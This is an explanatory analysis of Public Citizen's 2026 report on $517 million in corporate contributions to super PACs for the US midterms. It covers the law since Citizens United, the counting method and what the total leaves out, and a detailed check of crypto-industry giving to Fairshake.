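# Public Citizen's June 2026 report on $517 million in corporate spending on the US midterms

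## What the report is and how US law lets companies fund elections

On June 30, 2026, the US consumer group Public Citizen published *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a report by its research director Rick Claypool on the money companies put into federal elections. Claypool found that for-profit companies had given $517 million toward the 2026 midterms, the November elections for Congress, by March 31. That was more than the $461 million they gave in the whole 2024 cycle, which included a presidential race, and nearly three times the $184.1 million they gave in the 2022 cycle. (A cycle is the two calendar years that end with a federal election, so the 2026 cycle began on January 1, 2025.) Cryptocurrency, AI, Big Tech and online betting companies gave $294 million, or 57% of the total. All of the money went to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend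 without limit if they stay independent of candidates, and to hybrid PACs, a related type of committee. "Corporate supremacist" is Claypool's term for a super PAC that puts one industry's interests above either party or any candidate.

Ralph Nader, the lawyer and consumer advocate, founded Public Citizen in 1971. The group counts more than one million members and supporters, and it lobbies, sues and publishes research on issues including product safety and trade. It wants a constitutional amendment to overturn the Supreme Court decision that opened federal elections to corporate money. The press release for the report, *Corporate Political Spending Surges to Record-Shattering Levels*, quotes Claypool calling the spending "a disaster for democracy." The 2026 figures come from public filings that anyone can look up, but Public Citizen chose which spending to count and how to label it.

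### From a ban to unlimited gifts

According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers and enforces federal campaign finance law, corporations in the US may not give money to political parties or to candidates for Congress or the presidency. The ban applies to corporations of every size. Under the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*, for example, the owner of an incorporated "mom and pop" grocery store has to donate from a personal account, not the store's. A corporation may, however, set up its own political action committee (PAC), pay the committee's running costs and ask people to contribute to it. The PAC can give to candidates within legal limits, but only with money from its contributors, not from the corporation's treasury. The FEC treats a limited liability company as a corporation if it files its taxes as one or has publicly traded shares, and otherwise as a partnership,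 which may give to candidates within limits.

Until 2010 the ban also prohibited companies from paying for advertising that urged people to vote for or against a federal candidate, even if they produced it without any contact with a campaign. They also could not pay for broadcast, cable or satellite messages that named a candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. In January 2008 Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, released a film about Hillary Clinton, who was then running for the Democratic presidential nomination. It wanted to pay cable companies to offer the film free on demand just before the primaries, but it feared prosecution and sued the FEC. On January 21, 2010 the Supreme Court struck down both restrictions.

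The Court had earlier accepted, in *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce*, that government may keep corporate wealth from distorting elections. It rejected that argument in *Citizens United v. FEC*, reasoning that the First Amendment does not let government limit political speech because of who the speaker is or how much money the speaker has. Preventing corruption remained a possible reason for the ban. The Court had long allowed limits on gifts to candidates because a gift can be traded for official favors. But it held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption," as quoted in the FEC's summary of the case. It also said that shareholders who disliked their company's politics could object through the company's voting procedures. The Court left the ban on corporate contributions in place and upheld the rules that require spenders to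 disclose what they spend.

From January 2010, a company could buy its own election advertisements, but it still could not give money to a committee that would buy them. Contributions of that kind make up the $517 million.

The next case involved SpeechNow.org, a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent advertisements. Federal law capped gifts to such a group at $5,000. On March 26, 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down the cap. As the FEC describes the ruling, the judges started from the Supreme Court's premise that independent spending cannot corrupt, and reasoned that giving money to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. They upheld the requirement that the group register and report. Because SpeechNow planned to accept money only from individuals, the court did not decide whether corporations could also give.

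The FEC settled that question itself on July 22, 2010, when it allowed a committee called Commonsense Ten to take unlimited money from corporations and labor unions. In *AO 2010-11* (2010), the commission inferred this permission from the two court decisions read together. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that favors stricter rules, correctly pointed out that Congress had banned corporate gifts to federal PACs and that no court had struck down the ban. Companies' current use of super PACs therefore rests partly on an agency's inference. But if a company may spend $50 million on independent advertisements by itself, it is hard to see why the same money becomes corrupting when pooled with a competitor's. Claypool dates the era of corporate spending from *Citizens United*, which is reasonable shorthand, but a company's ability to give to a super PAC depends on both court decisions and the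 FEC's.

### The committees and the rule against coordination

A super PAC may take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. But foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and corporations chartered by Congress may not give, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC*.

Hybrid PACs came a year later, after the National Defense PAC sued for the right to give limited sums to candidates and also raise unlimited sums for independent spending. The FEC agreed to a court judgment in that case, *Carey v. FEC*, in August 2011 and extended the same terms to other independent committees that October. The FEC (2011) requires these committees to keep two bank accounts, put unlimited money only into the one that never gives to candidates, and split their overhead between the accounts in proportion to their activity. Companies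 may contribute only to the unlimited account.

The spending must be independent of candidates, because that was the Supreme Court's reason for allowing it. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test, and an advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts. First, someone other than the candidate must have paid for it. Second, it must have election content, for example by calling for a candidate's defeat, or by naming a House or Senate candidate in that candidate's own district or state within 90 days of the vote. Third, there must have been some dealing between the two sides. The third part is met if the candidate asked for the advertisement, helped decide its content or timing, or told the payer about the campaign's plans. It is also met if the payer hired a vendor or former staff member who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days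 and who passed on inside information. The law treats a coordinated advertisement as a gift to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

The coordination rules have broad exceptions. Information from a public source, including a candidate's own website, generally doesn't count as inside information. A campaign can therefore post the themes it wants to see in television ads, and a super PAC's use of that page doesn't by itself count as coordination. A consulting firm can also work for both the campaign and the super PAC if it keeps the two teams apart under a written firewall policy.

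On the day the report appeared, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, ruling 6 to 3 in *NRSC v. FEC* (Martin and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*). Companies still may not give to parties, so the ruling gave them no new way to spend treasury money on elections. The lawyers Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expected super PACs to stay popular with donors even if parties now attract more money.

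### Who has to be named, and when

Super PACs and hybrid PACs must name their donors to the FEC. Many nonprofits that pay for political activity do not have to, and critics call them dark money groups. Claypool mentions two types, 501(c)(4) organizations and 501(c)(6) business associations, both named after sections of the tax code. The second type includes the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and IBM. The Chamber was a large spender long before companies began using super PACs. An older Public Citizen analysis, covered in The Nation's *Guess Who's About to Buy Congress*, ranked it first among dark money groups in that year's campaign, with $31.8 million spent by October 25. Readers could guess from the Chamber's board and some membership lists which companies had funded that spending, but they could not look up which ones had paid or how much.

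For committees that do disclose, how much the public knows on a given day depends on when they file. In an election year, a PAC may file quarterly or monthly. Under the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* schedule, quarterly filers reported by April 15 on their activity through March 31, and their next report was not due until July 15. Monthly filers, who follow a separate FEC schedule, reported their March figures by April 20 and had also reported April and May by the time Claypool published. March 31 was therefore the latest date for which both groups had reported, which is presumably why the count stops there.

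The last regular reports before the election were due on October 22 and covered money received through October 14. The next were due on December 3, so a company that gave to a super PAC on October 15 might not appear in the filings until a month after Election Day. The FEC says committees may also have to report independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, but those reports cover spending and do little to reveal donors sooner.

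The FEC could not police any of this during the campaign because it lacked a quorum, which is four of its six commissioners. Without a quorum, Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service, the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the law stays in force, staff keep working and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. Weeks before the election, the commission was down to two members, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that on December 7 the Senate was about to vote on nominees who would restore the quorum. In the meantime, committees still had to file reports, but those that misreported their donors faced less risk of action by the FEC.

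### Why most companies stayed out until 2024

Companies have been allowed to fund elections since 2010, but for a long time few of them gave much. By Claypool's count, they gave $12.8 million in the 2010 cycle, $84.9 million in 2012 and $31.9 million in 2014. They gave about $615 million over the seven cycles from 2010 to 2022, compared with about $979 million in the 2024 cycle and the first fifteen months of the 2026 cycle combined.

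In *The Corporate Spending Surge* (2026), an essay from October, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen argues that large companies saw two risks in big gifts with their name attached. A politician they opposed might win anyway and take a harder line against them, and customers might object. Over time, he says, this caution became part of corporate culture, and using company funds on elections was not done. He writes that this was "probably" a big part of why companies held back, and cites no executive surveys or internal documents.

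It is still plausible. Advisers to companies were giving similar warnings in 2025. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *New Report Alerts Companies to New Level of Risk from Political Spending* (2025) describes how a $1 billion bribery scandal at the utility FirstEnergy led to top executives and directors losing their jobs and pushed down the share price, and how Elon Musk's political spending in 2024 exposed Tesla to partisan scrutiny. Neither case is quite what Weissman has in mind, since bribery is a crime and Musk is a person, not a company. But a board considering a public gift of $20 million would probably think of both. The Chamber of Commerce may be another part of the answer, because companies that wanted influence without the exposure could already give money to it.

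Cryptocurrency companies were the first to take the risk in large numbers. The Biden administration had concluded that core parts of their business broke existing law, so they had less to lose than a bank or a supermarket chain by making enemies in Washington. By August 2024 they had supplied 48% of the $248 million that corporations had given so far that cycle, according to a Public Citizen figure reported in Axios' *Crypto is dominating corporate election spending* (2024). According to Weissman, the consultants behind that campaign then pitched the approach to other industries, and online betting and AI companies adopted it for 2026.

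Weissman worries that companies in all industries will now lose their old reluctance to fund elections. That had not happened by March 2026. Ten donors from the crypto, tech and betting industries accounted for $262 million, about half of the total Claypool counted.

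## How the $517 million was counted and what it leaves out

Claypool counted contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and hybrid PACs, according to a note under the report's key findings. He used data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, for the 2010 to 2024 cycles, and the FEC's own records for 2026. His count leaves out some of the largest political gifts of the cycle, including everything billionaires gave in their own names.

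### From the filings to a total

Both sets of data, including OpenSecrets' figures, are based on what committees report to the FEC. The FEC's donor records separate individuals and committees from "organizations," which include companies, unions and charities, so someone has to pick out the companies. OpenSecrets did this for the cycles through 2024. Public Citizen did it for 2026, and Claypool does not explain how. The report names only the largest donors, so anyone who wants to check the full total has to repeat the sorting.

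The $5,000 floor makes almost no difference to the total, since a thousand companies giving $4,999 each would add $5 million, or about 1%. The floor also matches the older data, because an OpenSecrets spreadsheet of company gifts to super PACs from 2011 to 2018 lists only those above $5,000.

"For-profit corporation" is harder to define. Claypool uses "corporation" for a business of any legal form, and the donors he lists include many limited liability companies (LLCs) and at least one limited partnership. Some of them may not do much business. For example, his table describes EWB Services LLC, which gave $1.5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC aligned with President Trump, as an "Individual / Family Spending Vehicle." The table marks three other donors as "Unknown / Private." Together these four gave $4.5 million, or only 4%, of the $113 million that MAGA Inc. received in corporate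 gifts of $1 million or more, although MAGA Inc.'s donors may not be typical.

The Winklevoss Capital Fund is a much larger borderline case. It is an investment company of Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, the twins who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini. The fund gave $21.3 million to a super PAC that the twins had set up. If they had paid from their personal accounts, the gift would not have counted.

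This problem has existed since super PACs began. Public Citizen's *Corporations United* (2020), which covered the first ten years after *Citizens United*, listed a pair of Tennessee companies, Specialty Group Inc. and Kingston Pike Development LLC, as the second-largest corporate donor. Both were formed in September 2012, shortly before they gave $12.1 million to the super PAC of FreedomWorks, a conservative group. The money reportedly came from Richard Stephenson, a FreedomWorks board member who had founded a chain of cancer hospitals. If Claypool's series still includes those gifts, one man's money makes up about 14% of the corporate total for the 2012 cycle.

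The count also leaves out two ways that companies openly take part in elections. One is the traditional corporate PAC. According to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026), 1,648 of these raised $205 million in 2025. But a corporate PAC may not use the company's own money for contributions, so it makes sense to leave these out. The other is buying election advertisements directly, which *Citizens United* allowed, but this is rare. In 2025, companies, individuals and all other spenders that were not political committees reported a total of $0.4 million in independent expenditures. Even allowing for how few federal elections were held in 2025, including this spending would not change the total much.

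### FanDuel, Elon Musk and the Chamber of Commerce

The online betting company FanDuel gave $21.5 million by March 31. All of it counts toward the total because FanDuel is a for-profit company, every gift is above the minimum, and every recipient is an eligible type of committee. Win for America, the online betting industry's super PAC, received $19.5 million. Four super PACs that work on congressional races, two for each party, received $500,000 each, and a Republican committee called Black Bear PAC received $25,000.

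How the recipient spends the money does not affect whether a contribution is counted. Claypool cites reporting that Win for America would focus on state legislative races and pass money to committees working at that level. His total, which he describes as spending to influence federal elections, still includes FanDuel's $19.5 million because the company gave it to a committee that files with the FEC.

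The $517 million excludes gifts from individuals, so it includes none of Elon Musk's money. By August he had put more than $90 million toward the 2026 federal elections, according to Reuters' *The New Kingmakers* (2026), which is equal to 17% of Public Citizen's total. The total also leaves out gifts from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

The $517 million excludes dues that companies pay to the US Chamber of Commerce, even if the Chamber buys advertisements in a Senate race, because the Chamber is not a super PAC. Claypool could not easily have added them, since even when a company chooses to disclose what it gave the Chamber, nobody can tell what the money paid for. Public Citizen cited voluntary disclosures showing that Dow Chemical had given the Chamber about $13.5 million. The Chamber spent $143 million on elections and $956 million on lobbying in the decade after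 *Citizens United*, and Dow's money could have gone to elections, lobbying or something else.

In 2020 Public Citizen counted trade groups' own election spending as corporate money. It added $226 million from 30 such groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to $313 million in disclosed company gifts, and reported at least $539 million in corporate political spending over ten years. It argued that trade groups raise large sums from companies to advance companies' interests, but acknowledged that some also take money from individuals. The 2026 report counts only disclosed company gifts, which makes its $517 million total easier to verify. The comparable figure from the 2020 report is therefore $313 million, not $539 million.

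### Is it really a record?

Claypool's chart gives these totals for each cycle:

| Cycle | Type of election | Company gifts, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Midterm | $12.8 |
| 2012 | Presidential | $84.9 |
| 2014 | Midterm | $31.9 |
| 2016 | Presidential | $117.9 |
| 2018 | Midterm | $71.7 |
| 2020 | Presidential | $111.4 |
| 2022 | Midterm | $184.1 |
| 2024 | Presidential | $461.5 |
| 2026, through March 31 | Midterm | $517.5 |

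His comparisons are arithmetically correct. The 2026 figure is 12% above the 2024 figure, 2.8 times the 2022 figure, and 33% of the $1.58 billion he gives as the total since 2010. The nine amounts in the chart add up to $1.594 billion, slightly more than his total, but the 2026 share is still about a third.

The comparison with 2024 understates the change because it sets 15 months of the current cycle against all 24 months of the previous one. A fairer comparison uses Public Citizen's running total from August 2024, the twentieth month of the previous cycle. That total was $248 million (quoted in White, 2024), and companies had given more than twice as much by the fifteenth month of the 2026 cycle.

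The 15-month total is a poor basis for projecting spending over the full cycle, which would reach about $827 million at the same rate. Ten donors account for half the total, so a few decisions could raise or lower it substantially. Some of the early gifts also had little obvious connection to the midterms. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The gift counts as midterm money because the cycle began on January 1, although the midterms were almost 22 months away.

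Claypool does not mention inflation and seems not to have adjusted for it. His amounts for the five cycles from 2010 to 2018 add up to $319 million, close to the $313 million that Public Citizen found for the decade after January 2010. In 2026 dollars, his figure would be far higher. Adjusting for inflation of roughly 3% a year shrinks the increase over 2024 from 12% to about 7%, though the current cycle's total is still a record. The current cycle's share of all corporate money since 2010 also falls somewhat below a third, because a dollar given in 2012 was worth more.

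The change of data source is a more serious concern. If Public Citizen classified donors as corporate more readily than OpenSecrets did for earlier elections, that would account for part of the increase. But the 2026 total exceeds the 2024 total by $56 million, so about 11% of the 2026 total would have to be wrongly included for 2026 not to be a record. Doubtful LLCs alone probably don't explain a gap of that size, especially since OpenSecrets' spreadsheet of earlier gifts also included LLCs. No plausible classification error could explain the near-tripling since 2022.

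A small error could affect the claim that companies had already passed the 2024 total by March 31. It would matter less for the cycle as a whole, since companies could keep giving for another nine months.

### Money given and money spent

Claypool writes that corporations have "spent" $517 million to influence federal elections. That is accurate for the companies, which have given the money away, but a gift to a super PAC doesn't affect voters until the super PAC uses it. By the end of 2025, super PACs had done little with their money. The FEC reported that they received $1,101.7 million that year. Their independent expenditures, meaning payments for messages that openly support or oppose a federal candidate, were $45.7 million, about 4% of that.

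They had paid out $529.2 million in all. The rest of that money could have gone to salaries, fundraising, other committees or political work that does not count as an independent expenditure. They ended the year with $1,009.5 million in the bank.

Roughly $437 million of that balance was apparently left over from before 2025, because super PACs took in only $572.5 million more than they paid out that year. So money that a company gave in the 2024 cycle, which Claypool counts in that cycle, could pay for advertisements in 2026, and money from 2026 could still be unspent in 2028. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, started 2026 with $193 million and still had about $130 million to spend in August, according to Reuters.

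This doesn't affect the comparisons between cycles, because Claypool counts gifts in all of them, but it does affect what one can conclude about campaigns. The $517 million shows how much companies had committed by March 31, and is a poor measure of how much advertising voters had seen by then. A large unspent balance may also influence members of Congress who worry about becoming its target, but that effect would be hard to measure in dollars.

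### Dark money

Claypool says dark money probably makes his total an undercount. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that supports stricter disclosure rules, published an estimate for 2024. *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* (Massoglia 2025) counted election money from nonprofits and shell companies that do not reveal their funders. The $1.9 billion is about four times the $461 million in disclosed company gifts that Claypool found for the same cycle.

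About $1.3 billion of it went to super PACs. Another $315 million went to online advertising and $242 million to television advertising, most of it unreported to the FEC. The groups reported only $43 million in direct spending. Massoglia considers the total conservative because she could not track payments to influencers, ads on streaming services such as Hulu, or some local television ads.

Nobody knows how much of the $1.9 billion came from companies, but a large part probably did not. Future Forward USA Action, which supported Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris, supplied more than $304 million, about a sixth of the total. Groups favoring Democrats put in about $1.2 billion and groups favoring Republicans about $664 million. By contrast, Public Citizen found that the largest disclosed corporate donors of the 2010s gave only to super PACs that backed Republicans. This doesn't rule out large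 corporate gifts to Democratic nonprofits, but it is a reason not to treat dark money as corporate money. Public Citizen could trace nearly a quarter of the dark money it found for the 2010s to trade groups with corporate members. Most of the rest came from 501(c)(4) nonprofits, whose funding is much harder to classify.

Adding the Brennan Center's figure to Claypool's would also be wrong. The Brennan Center includes shell companies and Claypool includes LLCs, so an LLC with hidden owners that gave to a super PAC in 2024 could be in both totals.

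There are partial figures for 2026. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that the four main super PACs trying to win House and Senate seats for the two parties received $197.7 million from their affiliated dark money groups between January 2025 and June 2026. A separate analysis by Issue One (2026) ran through March, like Claypool's count. It found that the nonprofit American Action Network had supplied 22% (about $24 million) of the $110 million raised by the Congressional Leadership Fund, which works to elect House Republicans.

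Claypool's total includes companies' direct contributions to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC, such as FanDuel's $500,000. If FanDuel had given that money to the American Action Network, a nonprofit, which then passed it on, the super PAC would have received the same amount, but the total would have been $500,000 lower. The total excludes Anthropic's money for Public First Action, which supports AI regulation, because that group is also a nonprofit.

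Part of the rise in disclosed gifts could come from companies that used to give secretly and now give openly, and Claypool's data cannot rule this out. But hidden money also rose, from about $1 billion in 2020, the previous record, to Massoglia's figure of $1.9 billion in 2024, so there is no sign that donors in general were abandoning secrecy. In June, *Dark Money Strategies Evolve to Keep Funders Hidden* (Petry, 2026) reported that groups were relying more on unregulated online spending, and that some were using the rules to hide even traceable funders until after Election Day.

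### State races and personal fortunes

Claypool also leaves out money for state elections that donors do not report to the FEC, and he gives no national estimate of it. The sums can be large. Meta alone put $65 million into state-level super PACs, equal to 13% of his total. Meta's money and most of FanDuel's was meant to influence the state politicians who regulate their industries, but the total includes FanDuel's money and not Meta's because the two companies chose committees that file in different places. The $517 million therefore understates all corporate election money and somewhat overstates corporate money for Congress.

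Reuters found that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent more than $106 million in California on fighting a proposed wealth tax and on other state issues. The count excludes this spending because the money was his own and went to state politics.

Personal gifts are probably the largest omission. Americans for Tax Fairness, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, found in *Billionaires Buying Elections* that the 100 billionaire families who gave the most put $2.6 billion into the 2024 federal elections. That is more than five times the $461 million from companies. The group calculated that the families' gifts made up one dollar in every six spent, which implies total spending of nearly $16 billion. The companies' share would be about 3%.

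It makes sense to separate corporate donations from executives' personal ones, because an executive gives their own money while a company gives money that belongs to all its owners. *Citizens United* also concerned corporations, and Claypool wants to know how they have used the freedom it gave them.

But counting company gifts without their leaders' personal gifts can hide much of an industry's political weight. In 2020, Public Citizen found that the 20 largest corporate donors had given $118 million and that their leaders had personally given more than $127 million, some of it before 2010. In every case, the company and its leaders had similar political preferences. For instance, the poultry company Mountaire gave $8.6 million and its head, Ronald Cameron, gave more than $25 million, so a count of company gifts would include only about a quarter of their combined giving.

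### How it compares with the whole campaign

Political action committees of all kinds raised $6.3 billion between January 2025 and March 31, 2026, according to USAFacts' *Political action committee definition*. The $517 million in Claypool's count, which covers the same 15 months, equals about 8% of that total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the $6.3 billion may count the same dollar twice when one committee gives to another.

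Advertising gives a second, rougher comparison. AdImpact (2026), a firm that tracks political advertising, forecast $11.6 billion in spending for the 2026 cycle, compared with $8.9 billion in 2022 and $11.2 billion in 2024. The final figure was $12.06 billion, according to CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that this was the first time a midterm had exceeded a presidential cycle in ad spending.

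The $517 million equals 4.5% of the forecast and 4.3% of the final figure, but companies did not necessarily pay for that share of the advertising. AdImpact counts what all political advertisers spent on advertising over the full cycle, while Claypool counts what one type of donor gave to two types of committee in the first 15 months. Those committees also pay for staff and canvassing, pass money to one another and save some for later.

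The growth rates are easier to compare because each is relative to an earlier level of the same measure. Advertising in 2026 was about 36% higher than in the 2022 midterms. Company gifts were already 181% higher by March 31, seven months before the vote.

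## Cryptocurrency companies' $189 million and a gap in the Fairshake figures

Cryptocurrency companies gave $189 million of the $517 million, or 37%. Claypool credits them with the approach that AI and betting companies later copied. But his figures for their main super PAC, Fairshake, are about $47 million lower than those of another researcher who tracks crypto money. Roughly half of the difference is due to dates, and the other half is a gift from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that he appears to have left out.

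### How the 2024 campaign worked

Fairshake started in late 2023 with three main backers: the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in both crypto and AI companies. Rowe (2024), in *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*, reported that Coinbase's gift that June followed gifts of the same size from the other two. A committee with so few donors can agree on a plan quickly, without having to please a party or a broad membership.

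Fairshake passes much of its money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. According to Citation Needed's *FairShake*, a page that tracks the network's money, this split lets the network back candidates in both parties' primaries while calling itself nonpartisan, and its ads typically don't mention cryptocurrency. Voters see ads about whatever issue is likely to sway them, and only the candidates and people who follow campaign finance know which industry paid for them.

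In many districts one party is almost certain to win in November, so its primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. Dustin Duong (2026) of Americans for Financial Reform, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, found that the network typically spends in the primary of the party likely to win the seat, and often on candidates who were already likely to win. He puts its 2024 spending at $131 million across 71 congressional races. Backing favorites is a cheap way to gain allies in Congress, but it makes the network's win rate a poor measure of how many races its money decided.

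The third part of the method is to spend heavily against critics. In 2024 the main target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the industry's most vocal critics in Congress. According to the crypto exchange Binance, Fairshake and Defend American Jobs spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno, the Republican who defeated Brown. That was about 30% of the network's spending for the cycle.

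Nobody can say how much the money affected that result. Donald Trump carried Ohio comfortably on the same ballot, and a Democratic senator would have had a hard race there anyway. But the strategy could work even if the money didn't decide the race, because other members of Congress could see that a prominent critic had faced $40 million in hostile spending and was out of office. They had to decide whether opposing the industry was worth that risk. Brown himself seems to have softened his approach in response. Political strategists told Reuters that he was quiet about crypto, even conciliatory, when he ran for the Senate again in 2026.

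The network also helped Democrats it considered friendly. In Michigan's 2024 Senate race, it spent more than $10 million on Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, although her Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had dropped his earlier hostility to Bitcoin. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms*, describes Rogers as baffled by the snub. She regards the network's bipartisanship as superficial, a way to protect the industry in case Democrats won. She may be right about the motive, but $10 million was still substantial support for a Democrat in a close Senate race.

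The network followed the same pattern in the 2025 special elections. It spent $1.67 million on Randy Fine and more than half a million on Jimmy Patronis, both Republicans in Florida, and $1 million on James Walkinshaw in a Democratic primary in Virginia. All three won. White points out that Fine and Patronis then voted for the industry's two priority bills, one on stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value) and one on crypto market rules. But Republicans were generally more favorable to crypto, so both might well have voted that way without the money.

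In Illinois in 2026, Fairshake's affiliates spent $10.4 million trying to stop Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate, but she won it. In a Texas House primary, Duong counted $6.4 million in spending for Christian Menefee and against Al Green, a crypto skeptic. Menefee won, but many observers had thought his victory very likely from the start.

### Where the $189 million went

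By Claypool's count, crypto companies gave $82.6 million to Fairshake, or 44% of the $189 million. They gave another $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC. The Winklevoss brothers' investment company gave $21.3 million to the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports only Republicans. Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm, gave $10 million to Fellowship PAC. The remaining $19 million or so includes the $500,000 that Coinbase gave to each of the four congressional super PACs that FanDuel also supported.

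Crypto.com, an exchange that appears in the filings as Foris Dax, gave MAGA Inc. $35 million. Blockchain.com gave $5 million, the Winklevoss brothers' exchange Gemini gave $4.4 million and Ondo Finance gave $2.1 million. Several other crypto companies gave between $1 million and $1.2 million each.

A gift to MAGA Inc. differs from the 2024 method because it doesn't reward a friendly Democrat or threaten a hostile Republican with an industry-funded primary opponent. White interprets such gifts as an attempt to win favor with the president. The filings can't establish a motive, but a company that mainly wanted to influence Congress would have had more obvious places to put $35 million.

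The Digital Freedom Fund came out of a disagreement over strategy. Some crypto executives had objected to supporting even pro-crypto Democrats, White writes, because they thought electing Republicans mattered more. Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 and nothing in the 2026 cycle. The exchange Kraken, which had given Fairshake $1 million, also switched to the new fund. The fund had raised $22.4 million by March 31 but, according to Duong, had made no independent expenditures in the cycle by July 28.

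Fellowship PAC announced in September 2025 that it had $100 million committed, but its filing for that year showed no receipts and no cash. By March 31, 2026, it had taken in $11 million, nearly all of it from Cantor Fitzgerald. Howard Lutnick ran the firm before he became Trump's commerce secretary, and his sons run it now. Claypool lists the gift among those from the crypto, tech and betting industries because Cantor is the banker for Tether, a stablecoin company whose top lobbyist reportedly leads the PAC. That classification is reasonable, but another analyst could put Cantor under finance, which would lower the crypto figure to $179 million without changing the $517 million total.

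Claypool labels Fellowship PAC Republican. The PAC spent $500,000 to support Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, but Duong found that it also supported Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman, in a New York primary. So the label fits most of the PAC's donors' known connections better than it fits all of the PAC's activity.

If MAGA Inc., the Digital Freedom Fund and Fellowship PAC are all counted as Republican committees, cryptocurrency companies would have given slightly more to Republican committees ($87.5 million) than to Fairshake ($82.6 million). That would be striking because these companies are credited with inventing nonpartisan corporate spending, but whether it is true depends on the Andreessen Horowitz gift.

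### The $47 million difference

Claypool lists $48.5 million to Fairshake from Ripple, $33 million from Coinbase and about $1 million from a third company. He lists nothing from Andreessen Horowitz, which he says had "apparently shifted priorities" to an AI super PAC. White puts Ripple's gifts at $48 million, Coinbase's at $56 million and Andreessen Horowitz's at $24 million.

| Donor to Fairshake | Claypool | White | White minus Claypool |
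|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | $48.5 million | $48 million | About zero |
| Coinbase | $33 million | $56 million | $23 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0 | $24 million | $24 million |

The two researchers therefore agree on Ripple and differ by $47 million on the other two. White published about eight months before the election, and Claypool counted through March 31. The later cutoff can't explain the difference, because a later count should be higher and Fairshake received almost nothing in the meantime. Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC in June, shows only $380 in contributions from January through May.

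The difference for Coinbase comes from the dates of its gifts. Citation Needed, the site where White publishes her newsletter and her tracker, lists gifts of $15 million in March 2025, $5 million in April, $5 million in June and $8.1 million in October, which add up to Claypool's figure of $33.1 million. It also lists a $23 million gift dated December 20, 2024, which brings the total to White's $56 million.

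Claypool was right to leave out the December gift, because it came days before the 2026 cycle began. LittleSis' *Fairshake*, a list of donors drawn from FEC filings, lists it under the 2024 cycle. But White also had a reason to count it. Six days before the 2024 election, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced another $25 million for Fairshake to use ahead of the 2026 midterms, and the December gift was probably most of that money.

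Ripple made a similar promise a few weeks later. CoinDesk (2024) reported in November that the company had pledged $25 million, which would bring Fairshake's total for the next congressional election to $103 million. Ripple's next recorded gifts to the network, totaling $23.5 million, are dated January 21, 2025. Both companies promised money for the same election, but Ripple's gifts count toward 2026 and the other company's counts toward 2024 because it arrived a month earlier.

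### Andreessen Horowitz's missing gift

Citation Needed lists two gifts to Fairshake of $11.9 million each on December 10, 2025, well within the cycle, so dates can't explain the Andreessen Horowitz difference. It lists the gifts under the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with "Partner" beside each name. The gifts total $23.8 million, and Reuters found that the firm had given Fairshake at least that much.

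The FEC's rules on partnerships could account for both versions. A committee that receives money from a limited liability company taxed as a partnership has to attribute the gift to the partners. Leading the Future, an AI super PAC that the firm also funds, did this in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). It first listed $25 million from the firm's company, A16Z Capital Management, LLC, with a note to see the attribution below. It then listed $12.5 million under Andreessen's name and $12.5 million under Horowitz's, each marked as a partnership attribution. The total is still $25 million, because the last two entries only divide the first between the partners.

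Bloomberg Government and Claypool read the same filing differently. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, while Claypool counted the firm's gifts to Leading the Future as corporate money. If he treated the Fairshake gift as two personal donations, perhaps because someone sorted the donors by the names or codes in the FEC's data, he would have left it out of his count.

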